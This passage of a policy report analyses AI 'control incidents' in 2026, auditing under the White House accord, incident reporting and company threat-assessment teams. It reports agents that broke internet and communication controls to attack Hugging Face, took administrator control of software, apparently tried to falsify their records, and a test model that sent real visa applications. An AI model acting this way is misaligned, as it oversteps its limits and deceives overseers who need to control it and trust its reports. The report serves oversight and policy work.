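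The agencies call these events control incidents. According to The National Law Review, a control incident occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's explicit or implicit limits, whether those limits define the task or keep people in charge. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it, so the agencies treat a criminal's hijacking of an agent with planted instructions as an ordinary attack. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

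The Hugging Face case fits the definition well. OpenAI told its agents to attack particular test programs, not another company. The agents got past controls on internet access and communication, and the consequences were clearly significant. The case fits even though OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, because the definition depends on whether they stayed within their task.

Agents that followed other agents are harder to classify. On the message board, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another told it to go ahead. If the second agent counts as an adversary, the first was following an adversary's instructions. The attack as a whole would still be a control incident, because no person or outside attacker directed the agent that gave the order. The definition therefore works best when investigators apply it to the whole group of agents.

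The definition would also have covered events before July. Agents had already caused a control incident in late June, when they took administrator control of OpenAI's software, even though no other company had been harmed. On 8 May, an agent tried and failed to get internet access that OpenAI had denied it, which was closer to a near-miss.

It is less clear whether the Irregular tests involved control incidents. The agencies list exploiting a weakness caused by human error as one form of control incident, so a misconfigured test does not rule one out. But if the operator's instructions mistakenly directed a model to target a real company, the model would have been following instructions. An investigator would need to read the exact instructions before deciding.

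### From preparation to reporting

The agencies group the ten practices into five phases. The table lists the main recommendations, as summarised by The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA, alongside OpenAI's account of its own case.

| Phase | Main recommendations | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Give agents only the access they need, expect them to find any gap, and start only if senior leaders accept the risk | Many agents shared one login for the software they attacked |
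| Detect | Monitor the agents, their reasoning and the network, and keep agents away from the monitors | A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June |
| Respond | Save the evidence, shut down the agents involved and check similar ones | Staff let the run continue after the alarm |
| Recover | Restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the incident | Tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were online again on 8 July |
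| Report | Tell the affected organisations, the government and the public | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

The agencies suggest replaying the incident as one way to check the new controls. This might not have protected Hugging Face, because a replay only shows that the old route is closed. OpenAI had closed the flaw that agents used in June, but agents found a different one in July. The advice to expect agents to find any gap would have been more useful, because it is a reason to use several independent barriers.

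The agencies give independent evaluators and auditors the job of assessing a company's controls, monitoring and procedures for detecting incidents before anything goes wrong. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for external auditors. Such evaluators might have asked OpenAI why an alarm about an escaping agent could go no further than the staff on call.

The practices also address the problem METR had with its AI assistant. They advise investigators to have people verify the key facts and to have models from a different family cross-check them. By that standard, METR made a mistake in using Sol to investigate Sol's own activity, although it could hardly have read everything by hand. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. A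 company that follows the agencies' warning against relying on AI alone will need many more human reviewers or a good way to choose what they read.

After an incident, the company should notify every organisation whose systems its agents compromised or exploited, including those the agents only passed through to reach another target. It should meet its legal duties, such as reporting cybersecurity incidents to CISA and informing law enforcement where required. It should then voluntarily tell CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre about control incidents and near-misses, focusing on what the agents did without permission and why. The agencies also want companies to inform the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

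### Should reporting be voluntary?

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to report some safety incidents, but the Hugging Face break-in may not have been one of these. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that three of the four kinds of reportable incident involve actual harm, such as injury or, in the most severe cases, more than a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to produce this behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

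Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before METR and Redwood published evidence that agents had tried to falsify their records. That evidence strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but it does much less to show a greater risk of catastrophe, which Arnold and Llerena thought was the hardest condition to meet. A company's lawyers could still reasonably conclude that the company had no duty to report.

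The best argument for mandatory reporting is that, under a voluntary system, a company that discloses an incident can fare worse than one that hides it. OpenAI gave outsiders more than a thousand transcripts and published its own mistakes, then received hostile letters from senators. A rival that kept a similar incident quiet would have avoided those letters. A legal duty to report would remove that advantage. Arnold and Llerena also object to laws that require a company to establish deception or catastrophic risk before it must report, since officials need the report to find out whether either exists.

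Defenders of voluntary reporting can point to the quality of the information METR and Redwood obtained. The state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, while OpenAI allowed investigators to read its agents' reasoning and come back when the data was inadequate. A company facing penalties might let its lawyers write the report and provide only what the law requires. It might also look less carefully for incidents, since it wouldn't have to report those it never discovered. If there were thousands of escapes in one summer, mandatory reports could overwhelm an office as small as CAISI.

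Arnold and Llerena accept much of this and suggest ways to reduce the burden. Companies could send a brief notice first and the details after they have contained the problem, or report less serious events periodically, with names removed. Legal minimum standards for risk assessments would make it harder for a company to avoid reporting by not looking for problems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a compatible proposal from METR, under which companies would log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious ones.

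The summer's cases support a legal duty to send a brief notice when an agent enters someone else's system, while fuller investigations remain cooperative for now. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would give large AI suppliers to the Pentagon 72 hours to report security incidents. OpenAI would have met a 72-hour limit in the Hugging Face case if the clock had started when it identified its agents as the likely attackers. In the Medicare case, it would have missed the limit by at least a week.

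When the time limit starts to run could matter even more than its length. If a 72-hour limit had applied to any control incident and had run from the alarm of 27 June, OpenAI would have had to report by 30 June, 11 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials might have missed the danger, as OpenAI's own staff did, but they would have had a chance to ask why the test was still running.

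## Autumn 2026: the White House accord and its auditors

President Trump continued to oppose a federal law on AI safety even after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On 29 September 2026, he and the leaders of six companies instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies check their own controls and have outsiders check them as well.

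The company signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of his company SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The signatories differ from the group of companies that let CAISI test their models. Meta and Nvidia were not part of the agreements CAISI announced in May, and Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, did not sign the accord.

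### What the companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes all four commitments. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment. Its controls must cover areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from entering computer systems "in unintended ways", as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

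An internal team then checks that the controls work and that faults get fixed. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and receives reports from the internal staff and the external assessor.

OpenAI's alarm of 27 June shows how these layers might work together. The monitoring tool, a control, detected the agents, but on-call staff let the test continue. An internal team that reviewed such alarms might have noticed that nobody had told senior leaders. If that team had missed it, an outside auditor could have found the decision in the records, though perhaps only months later. The board committee would then have had to make sure the company changed its rule on who is told about an alarm.

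In 2023, companies promised that their models would be tested before release, partly by independent experts (Biden-Harris Administration's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Under the new accord, outside auditors check controls, but none of the four commitments requires them to test a model before its public release.

The commitments do not define "robust" controls or an "independent" auditor. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write standards themselves. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish an audit, show it to the government or delay a release because of it. The listed threats do not include nuclear weapons, although the list only gives examples and a company could add them.

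Some vagueness is sensible, because nobody has much experience of auditing AI agents and a detailed rulebook could soon be out of date. But under the accord, auditors assess whether controls are "operating as intended", which is a weaker test than whether they are good enough. If a company's rule lets on-call staff decide whether to stop a dangerous test, and they decide badly, an auditor could still find that everyone followed the rule.

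### The first deadlines

Members of the White House's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to have" the board committee meet by the same day to review compliance with the accord. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still describes the accord as nonbinding.

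The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards in place. Starting early could help, because an auditor can point out gaps while a company is still writing its rules. But an auditor that helps write the rules will later be checking its own work.

The order of the dates also affects who chooses the auditor. If the board committee first meets in January, managers may already have signed a contract in December. Financial auditing had a similar problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress passed a law in 2002 that made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor. An AI company could likewise let its committee approve the choice, even if the committee had to hold its first meeting early.

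The wording also changed between September and December. The accord allows an auditor or an evaluator to assess the controls, while the White House's December statement mentions only an auditor and refers to monitoring "model safety". Checking whether staff respond to alarms takes different skills from checking whether a model is dangerous, so a firm hired to do both might do only one well.

### Auditors, evaluators and embedded evaluators

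An external evaluator tests a company's models or investigates its incidents, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. An external auditor checks whether the company keeps its own rules and commitments. Earlier in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company on an ongoing basis. Amodei made Anthropic's pledge in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it.

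The table shows how the jobs would typically differ, and what each might have contributed in the Hugging Face case.

| | External evaluator | External auditor | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | What can the model do, or why did it do this? | Does the company follow its rules, and do its controls work? | What are the company's models doing now? |
| When | Before a release or after an incident | At regular intervals | All the time |
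| Access needed | Models without safeguards, transcripts, researchers | Policies, alarm records, records of decisions, staff | Current tests and the alarms they raise |
| Hugging Face case | Explain why the agents attacked | Ask why the June alarm went no higher | See the alarm while the test was still running |

Embedded evaluators have the best chance of preventing harm because they can raise a concern before it is too late. But they also face more pressure, since working beside a company's researchers every day may lead them to share the researchers' assumptions. They also need access to leaders who can stop tests. Some OpenAI staff already knew about the agents' message board in May, so another person who knew would have made little difference without that access.

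An auditor has more distance but can't read everything, and usually has to examine a sample. Suppose that staff mishandle 5% of a company's alarms. If an auditor picks 59 alarms at random, the chance that at least one of them is a mishandled alarm is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95.

If the company had 1,000 alarms and mishandled only one, the same sample would have a 5.9% chance of including it. Random checks are good at finding repeated mistakes but usually miss a single bad decision, and the decision to continue the test on 27 June may have been a rare one. An auditor should therefore also review all the most serious alarms, such as those raised when an agent reached the internet without permission.

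This requires access to the company's full records. METR and Redwood had to ask OpenAI for each set of data, but a contract could give an auditor the right to search the records from the start.

Even complete records of alarms would leave out some warnings from staff. On the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face attack. Duball notes that the report drew on company emails. An auditor would have to speak to staff privately, and perhaps read some of their correspondence, to learn of such concerns.

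This access also creates risks. An auditor's notes on how a company detects misbehaving agents would be valuable to a thief, and Irregular's misconfigured tests showed that outsiders can cause incidents as well as investigate them.

### Who could do the work, and who pays

METR and Redwood know how to interpret an agent's behaviour, but they sent only three people to OpenAI, and six companies now need auditors at about the same time. Security firms such as CrowdStrike are larger and can trace what an agent did on a network. Big accounting firms have decades of practice checking whether staff follow procedures, though most of their auditors couldn't tell a thorough red-teaming exercise from a superficial one. A team from several organisations would probably do better than any of them alone.

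Organisations that have helped a company have a conflict of interest when they audit it. After their work in 2025, CAISI and AISI know Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards better than almost any other outsider, but as auditors they would be judging fixes they had recommended.

The companies are to hire the auditors, so presumably they will also pay them. An auditor who writes a harsh report may lose the client. METR took no fee from OpenAI, but a small nonprofit would find it hard to audit several companies regularly for free.

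A shared fund would work better. Each company could pay in a fixed amount, and an outside body could assign the auditors, so that no company could reward a lenient one. This would cost the companies little more than hiring auditors separately, but they would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and the outside body would need enough expertise to judge the auditors.

The auditor reports to the committee of the board so that bad news can get past the managers responsible for it. But the committee's independence depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholders' votes and can replace directors who displease him. A finding that the committee ignored could also stay secret, since the accord gives the auditor no one else to tell. A company could fix much of this voluntarily by promising to publish a summary of each audit, including any recommendations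 it had rejected.

### The Super Intelligence Force

At the signing, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", according to Rugaber and colleagues. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that later agreed the December dates with the companies. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead the task force.

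The leaders come from national intelligence and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has access to classified knowledge of foreign threats. He also chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the auditing of listed companies, from 2017 to 2020. The FTC protects consumers and competition, and can take action against companies that deceive the public. On the day of the accord, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with harmful uses of AI, but did not mention the FTC.

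Semafor's Ashley Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. It has 120 days to report, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the count began on 15 October, the report is due by 12 February 2027, shortly after the accord's January deadline. The president could then learn from it which companies had hired an auditor and set standards on time, but it would be too early to learn much about the quality of the audits.

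An incident at Anthropic prompted the Force's first action. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. Whether this counts as a control incident depends on the model's instructions. If Anthropic had told the model to practise filling in forms and it sent real ones to the government, the event would be much closer to the agencies' definition than if someone had told it to apply and had mistakenly connected the test to the real website.

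The Force told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This was much sterner than the voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October. The accord's four commitments don't mention reporting incidents to the government, so a company could fairly ask what would happen if it stayed silent. But few companies would want to take that risk after export controls took Anthropic's models offline in June.

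The obvious gap is CISA, which Geller reported has been absent from public discussion of the task force. Operators of power and water systems are among the most likely victims if an agent escapes, and few of them have regular contact with the director of national intelligence. The director can warn the president about a threat, but these operators also need someone to tell them which servers to disconnect.

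The Justice Department set up its own task force in November. Unlike auditors under a voluntary accord, prosecutors can compel evidence and bring charges.

### The case for self-policing

Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a significant step and said its layers of audits should give people more confidence in the technology. He also told reporters it was only a start. Jensen Huang argued that innovation and safety don't conflict, because companies are developing technology to make AI safer as well as more capable.

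The strongest argument for their position is that Congress had produced no alternative. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the solutions in an earlier House report and described consensus as elusive. The accord could put outside auditors into six companies within months. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law later. Standards that auditors had already tried out would give Congress a better starting point.

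Over the summer, METR and Redwood found a motive for the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI had not mentioned in its first announcement. They needed OpenAI's data and help from its staff, but they didn't need to have built the model. Their finding is evidence against another reason Trump gave for trusting the companies, that models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them.

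He also expected the companies to police each other, because their businesses would suffer if something went wrong (Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). A serious accident at one company could bring strict regulation for all six, so each does have some reason to worry about the most careless one. But the accord gives no company a right to inspect another. The companies will also write the standards together, and all of them would find easy standards cheaper to meet.

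### The case against

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House announced no way of enforcing the commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion".

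Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued to NPR that risks will fall only with robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. His point about the race is the hardest for the accord's defenders to answer. If an auditor tells a company to spend two months repairing its monitoring before it trains another model, and a rival's auditor is less demanding, the company that follows the advice falls behind. A binding rule, unlike the accord, would impose the same delay on both.

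Liability already gives companies some reason to be careful. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow have filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. They allege that OpenAI broke California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

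Audits could make such claims easier to prove, because a written warning that a company ignored would be strong evidence for a victim. That risk might push the company to fix the fault quickly, but it might also lead its lawyers to keep audits narrow or structure them so that the company can claim legal privilege over the findings. Companies already have a model for involving lawyers in technical investigations, since OpenAI's outside lawyers worked with CrowdStrike after the July attack. A law could ease this conflict by requiring companies to disclose serious findings and protecting auditors who report them honestly.

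The accord may be more enforceable than it looks, because a company that publicly claims to have controls it doesn't have could be deceiving its customers. The FTC could act against this under its existing powers, and its chairman helps lead the Force. But the promises are vague, and a company that only said it "will aim to" hold a board meeting has not deceived anyone if the meeting is late. The minimum standards due in January could make enforcement easier, since a specific public standard is much easier to break than a promise of robust controls.

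### Audits required by state law

Illinois goes further than the accord in SB 315, which makes audits a legal duty from 2028. A company can leave the accord when an audit becomes inconvenient, but it can't opt out of a state law that applies to it. The duty begins about a year after the companies are due to have hired auditors under the accord. They could use that year to learn what a useful audit involves, and Illinois could learn from their mistakes.

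California legislators introduced two bills in 2025 on certifying and auditing AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would have the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify the safety of developers' AI systems. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing audits that state law requires. It would also restrict auditors' conflicts of interest and give people a way to report their misconduct.

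| | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The accord | Companies promise to hire an auditor or evaluator | They can choose a lenient one or withdraw |
| Illinois SB 315 | Makes audits a duty from 2028 | A duty alone doesn't ensure a good auditor |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Rewards certified developers with legal protection | Developers may look for the easiest certificate |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Regulates the people who do audits | It doesn't itself require a developer to have one |

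SB 813 would conflict most with Pascal's argument, because it would shield certified developers from some of the liability he considers essential. This might be worthwhile if certification were strict enough that developers had to make real improvements to earn it. If certification were weak, victims would lose a legal claim and get little safety in return. The state would therefore have to inspect the certifiers' work and withdraw approval from those that pass nearly everyone.

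AB 1405 would complement a duty like the one in Illinois, because a developer looking for a lenient auditor would at least have to choose one that the state could hold to account. The draft Great American AI Act would do something similar nationally by having CAISI license private auditors. CAISI would need many more staff for this, and a secure enough position to refuse a licence to a firm the AI companies liked.

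Federal action could also weaken the state laws. Congress has already tried to override state AI rules, according to Duball. If a future attempt succeeded before 2028 without creating a federal audit requirement, Illinois's requirement might never take effect.

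## Organising a company's threat-assessment team

Each signatory of the White House accord agreed to form an internal team by the end of December 2026 to check whether the company's controls work. A company also needs people to identify the threats those controls must stop. It should keep the two groups separate, because people who write a threat profile are less likely than others to notice an attacker they left out.

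### How the large companies divide the work

In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) divided the work among several groups. A preparedness team measured the models' dangerous abilities, and safety researchers studied how to make systems follow human intent. Platform-safety teams wrote the usage policies, monitored use, acted against rule-breakers and shared what they learned with the researchers. A Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments weighed the results and advised the leadership.

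That arrangement may not have lasted. Goryachev (2026), a commentator relaying a Financial Times report, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team and spread its biological and cyber evaluations among senior staff elsewhere. With specialists spread across teams, a biologist who sits with the engineers building a classifier can correct it the same day. But someone still has to notice threats that fall between two teams' responsibilities, such as a break-in at a laboratory that stores pathogens.

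Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests new models for dangerous abilities. A separate Safeguards team, which includes threat-intelligence investigators, runs the classifiers and bans accounts. Google DeepMind tests frontier models, while Google's company-wide Threat Intelligence Group tracks attackers. Microsoft has a central AI Red Team that serves its product groups. In companies as large as Google and Microsoft, a warning may have to pass through several departments before it reaches the people testing the next model.

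Government relations differs from the other functions because much of the job is selling. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that Driscoll will advise OpenAI's leaders on how AI can improve national security and help its teams understand what security organisations need. Anthropic's head of federal civilian work, Joel Meyer, is a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, according to CSET's *Advisory Board*. People like these know whom to call at government agencies, but they also have a reason not to annoy those agencies, so the assessment team should have its own contacts at CAISI and the NSA.

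A company starting now could copy this division of labour and give each assessment a single owner, who writes the threat profiles, commissions the tests and signs the final memo. Someone else should run the safeguards, so that the owner isn't assessing their own work. The owner should also meet the threat-intelligence investigators regularly. After the Monterrey attack, for example, the owner could have added a profile of an attacker with no prior interest in control systems, and the red team could have tested whether the next model suggests control systems as targets unprompted.

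### Ways to bring in outsiders

No team has all the knowledge it needs on its own payroll. The table compares the usual ways to get it.

| Arrangement | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Deep, and combined with knowledge of the model | Low | Months to hire, then immediate | Can see company secrets, but needs a clearance for government ones |
| Contractor | Narrow and up to date | Limited by the hope of more work | Days, if the contract is already in place | May have its own cleared staff and secure rooms |
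| Research partner | Strong on methods | Higher, if it can publish | Usually months | Wants to publish, so both sides must agree on redactions |
| Advisory council | Broad, often from senior government posts | Varies with members' other jobs | Slow, unless members take calls between meetings | Members may not pass on secrets from their old jobs |
| Seconded official | Knows what the agency worries about | Independent of the company but not of the agency | Slow, because lawyers on both sides must agree terms | Keeps a clearance, but needs an approved room to use it |

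When a release is only weeks away, a company will mostly depend on employees and on contractors it has already signed. It needs to start the other arrangements months earlier.

A seconded official would bring current knowledge, and the Defense Department can legally exchange staff with private companies for limited periods. But the official would still owe loyalty to their agency. If someone from the NSA joined the team, the company would be showing its draft assessment to the agency that decides whether its model is covered. An official from an agency with no role in that decision would be a safer choice.

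OpenAI's work with embedded assessors is the best-documented recent example of a research partnership. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

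*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms for working inside OpenAI, which are useful to anyone drafting a similar contract. Six people will work there for four months and publish two reports, including a list of the questions they couldn't assess. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removals weaken its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This keeps rumours out of the reports, but it also lets OpenAI make an awkward fact harder to publish by not confirming it. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

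Critics focused on access to staff. Altman had promised "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

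The restriction on staff is the more damaging of the two. A company has fair reasons to keep outsiders from reading every message its employees send, because many concern customers or personal matters. But an employee worried about a test is unlikely to tell the assessors if the company will hear about it first. A contract could let any employee speak to the assessors in confidence and still require independent evidence before publication.

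### Advisory councils

Anthropic's National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council began in August 2025 with 11 members. They included two former heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby; Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director; David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director; Patrick Shanahan, acting defence secretary in Trump's first term; and two former senators, Roy Blunt and Jon Tester (Anthropic, 2025).

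Few companies could hire that much experience, but the council's stated job is to find uses for AI that strengthen the United States and its close allies, to deepen partnerships with the public sector, and to support industry standards, not to assess threats. *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*, from Tom's Hardware, presents it as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a lucrative market. Most of the announcement fits that interpretation. The council may still help the assessment team, for instance by explaining how an agency is likely to react to a request, but a company shouldn't count such a body as an outside check on its models.

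At the time, neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a dedicated national-security council, according to Reuters. That December, OpenAI announced its Frontier Risk Council, whose task is much closer to threat assessment. Techzine's *OpenAI warns of cyber risks posed by new AI models* describes the council as a group of experienced cybersecurity specialists who would work with OpenAI's technical teams to assess risks and develop safeguards, starting with hacking.

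A council will be more useful if the owner of an assessment sends it written questions. A former NSA official would tell the company more if asked "Which of our six threat profiles is the least realistic, and why?" than if shown a presentation about its progress. Each answer also needs a note of how current the adviser's knowledge is, because someone who left office in 2021 may know a great deal about how a foreign service is organised but little about what its hackers do with AI now.

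### Clearances for people, buildings and owners

A company has to meet several sets of rules to use current classified information, and hiring a former official doesn't satisfy any of them. Former officials normally lose their access when they leave government, and they must still protect the classified information they learned there.

An agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor anyone applying for a security clearance and show that the job requires classified information. The applicant, who normally has to be a US citizen, discloses past jobs, addresses, foreign contacts and debts, and government investigators check them. Getting a Top Secret clearance can easily take longer than an AI company's schedule for releasing a model. Even cleared employees may see only the classified information that a particular task requires, so a clearance alone doesn't give them access to what the NSA knows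 about Chinese hackers.

The company normally needs its own clearance too, called a facility clearance. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company for work that requires classified access. The company must then get clearances for its senior manager and the people responsible for security and insider threats. To store secret documents or run a model on secret data, it also needs approval for the rooms and computers it will use.

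A company may want a classified briefing about who might use its model in an attack, but its voluntary testing agreement may not involve any classified work for its staff. Companies usually get access to classified information by selling something to the government. The Department of Homeland Security has also had a programme that sponsors security clearances for some private-sector people who help protect critical infrastructure. They read the material in government buildings, so their employers don't need secure rooms.

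Foreign investment can delay a company's facility clearance. The company has to disclose its foreign shareholders, lenders and directors, and the government decides whether they could influence classified work. A board resolution excluding the investor from that work may be enough if the stake is small, but the government may require cleared US citizens to vote the foreign owner's shares if the stake is a controlling one. An AI company that plans to do classified work should consult a security lawyer before it gives a foreign fund a board seat, because the deal would be much harder to undo later.

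Many leading AI researchers aren't US citizens. The government can occasionally give a non-citizen limited access to lower levels of classified information, but this is rare and doesn't extend to nuclear weapons secrets. The person who knows a model best may therefore be unable to take part in classified tests of it. The company can partly make up for this by having that person build the testing software and train the cleared staff beforehand. Nearly all of the assessment work is unclassified, so restricting all of it to citizens would be a mistake.

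### The special rules for nuclear weapons

The Atomic Energy Act automatically makes information about the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret. The Act calls this information "Restricted Data", and it stays secret until the Energy Department removes it from that category. The department runs its own clearances, L and Q, and the most sensitive material requires Q. A company under foreign control may need an extra government finding before it can see Restricted Data, even if it already has a facility clearance.

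OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that nuclear-weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context" and, like the Frontier Model Forum, points to the physical barriers to building a weapon. OpenAI concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats and plans to consult national-security officials about nuclear ones.

That is a defensible choice of priorities, but a team without access to Restricted Data should write "not assessed for weapon design" in its final assessment rather than "low risk", so that readers don't mistake the lack of a test for a good result. Uncleared staff should also not test a model by trying to get weapon designs out of it. If a model produces something that looks like one anyway, they should stop, keep a single copy under tight control, and ask the Energy Department what to do. Emailing it to colleagues for an opinion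 could spread information the law protects.

### Getting a usable answer out of a secret test

A cleared employee might watch officials test a model on a classified system and learn that it is dangerous. The employee is not allowed to tell the uncleared engineers who have to fix the problem what it is. Even a vague hint can't be given on the employee's judgment alone, because someone at the agency with authority over classification has to approve the wording.

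Intelligence agencies often write a "tearline" for this purpose, a short version of a secret report that people with a lower clearance, or none, may read. For model tests, the company and the agency could agree on the permitted answers before they start. For example:

- no change needed
- repeat the tests on industrial control systems with an expert helping the model
- restrict the model to approved customers
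- delay the release and have the chief executive call this number

If the agency chooses one of four answers, it conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it instead reported which of 50 secret tasks the model had solved, it could convey up to 50 bits, and someone who already knew a little about the tasks might infer much more about them. This is why agencies will often approve a short list of actions when they won't approve a table of results. Even a one-bit answer may be unsafe to release, however, because a single bit can be secret, such as whether the agency knows about a particular flaw.

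Even an action can reveal sensitive information. If officials ask a company to retest only its model's knowledge of one brand of valve controller, they reveal that the brand matters. They could hide this by requesting six retests when they need only one. If each retest took two people a day, the five decoys would take ten person-days, which would be worthwhile if the needed test prevented an attack. The nuclear classifier is a more ambitious version of this approach, because NNSA turned its secrets into a list of indicators that Anthropic's engineers could use.

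The executive who decides on the release should know in advance that they may receive a recommendation with little explanation. If the company has a facility clearance, at least one senior manager is cleared and may be able to hear the reasons in a secure room. Otherwise, the chief executive has to decide whether to trust the recommendation without hearing the reasons.

### Who can stop a release

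OpenAI has published its decision rules in more detail than most AI companies. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group reads the test results and recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can ask for information, and the board can reverse a decision.

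OpenAI's experts can warn against a release but can't block it. Someone must have final authority, and a chief executive can weigh things an expert panel can't, such as whether the new model would help stop an attack already under way. But the chief executive also answers to investors for a late product and appoints the people giving the warnings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, so these rules may change.

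People disagree about how much power the board committee has. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's corporate structure, writes that the committee "supposedly" has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. A right to reverse decisions is much less useful if the committee learns of a release from the news, because users will already have had the model and some may have found targets to attack with it.

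In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed stronger rules for training, which would require a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Ideally, this would be a "safety case", a detailed argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI accepts that AI isn't ready for that much rigour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, adds that several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, should review the document, and that each should be able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a serious safety alarm in time, the run should pause automatically.

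Several vetoes help only if the reviewers look separately. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of spotting a serious fault. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one spots it is

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

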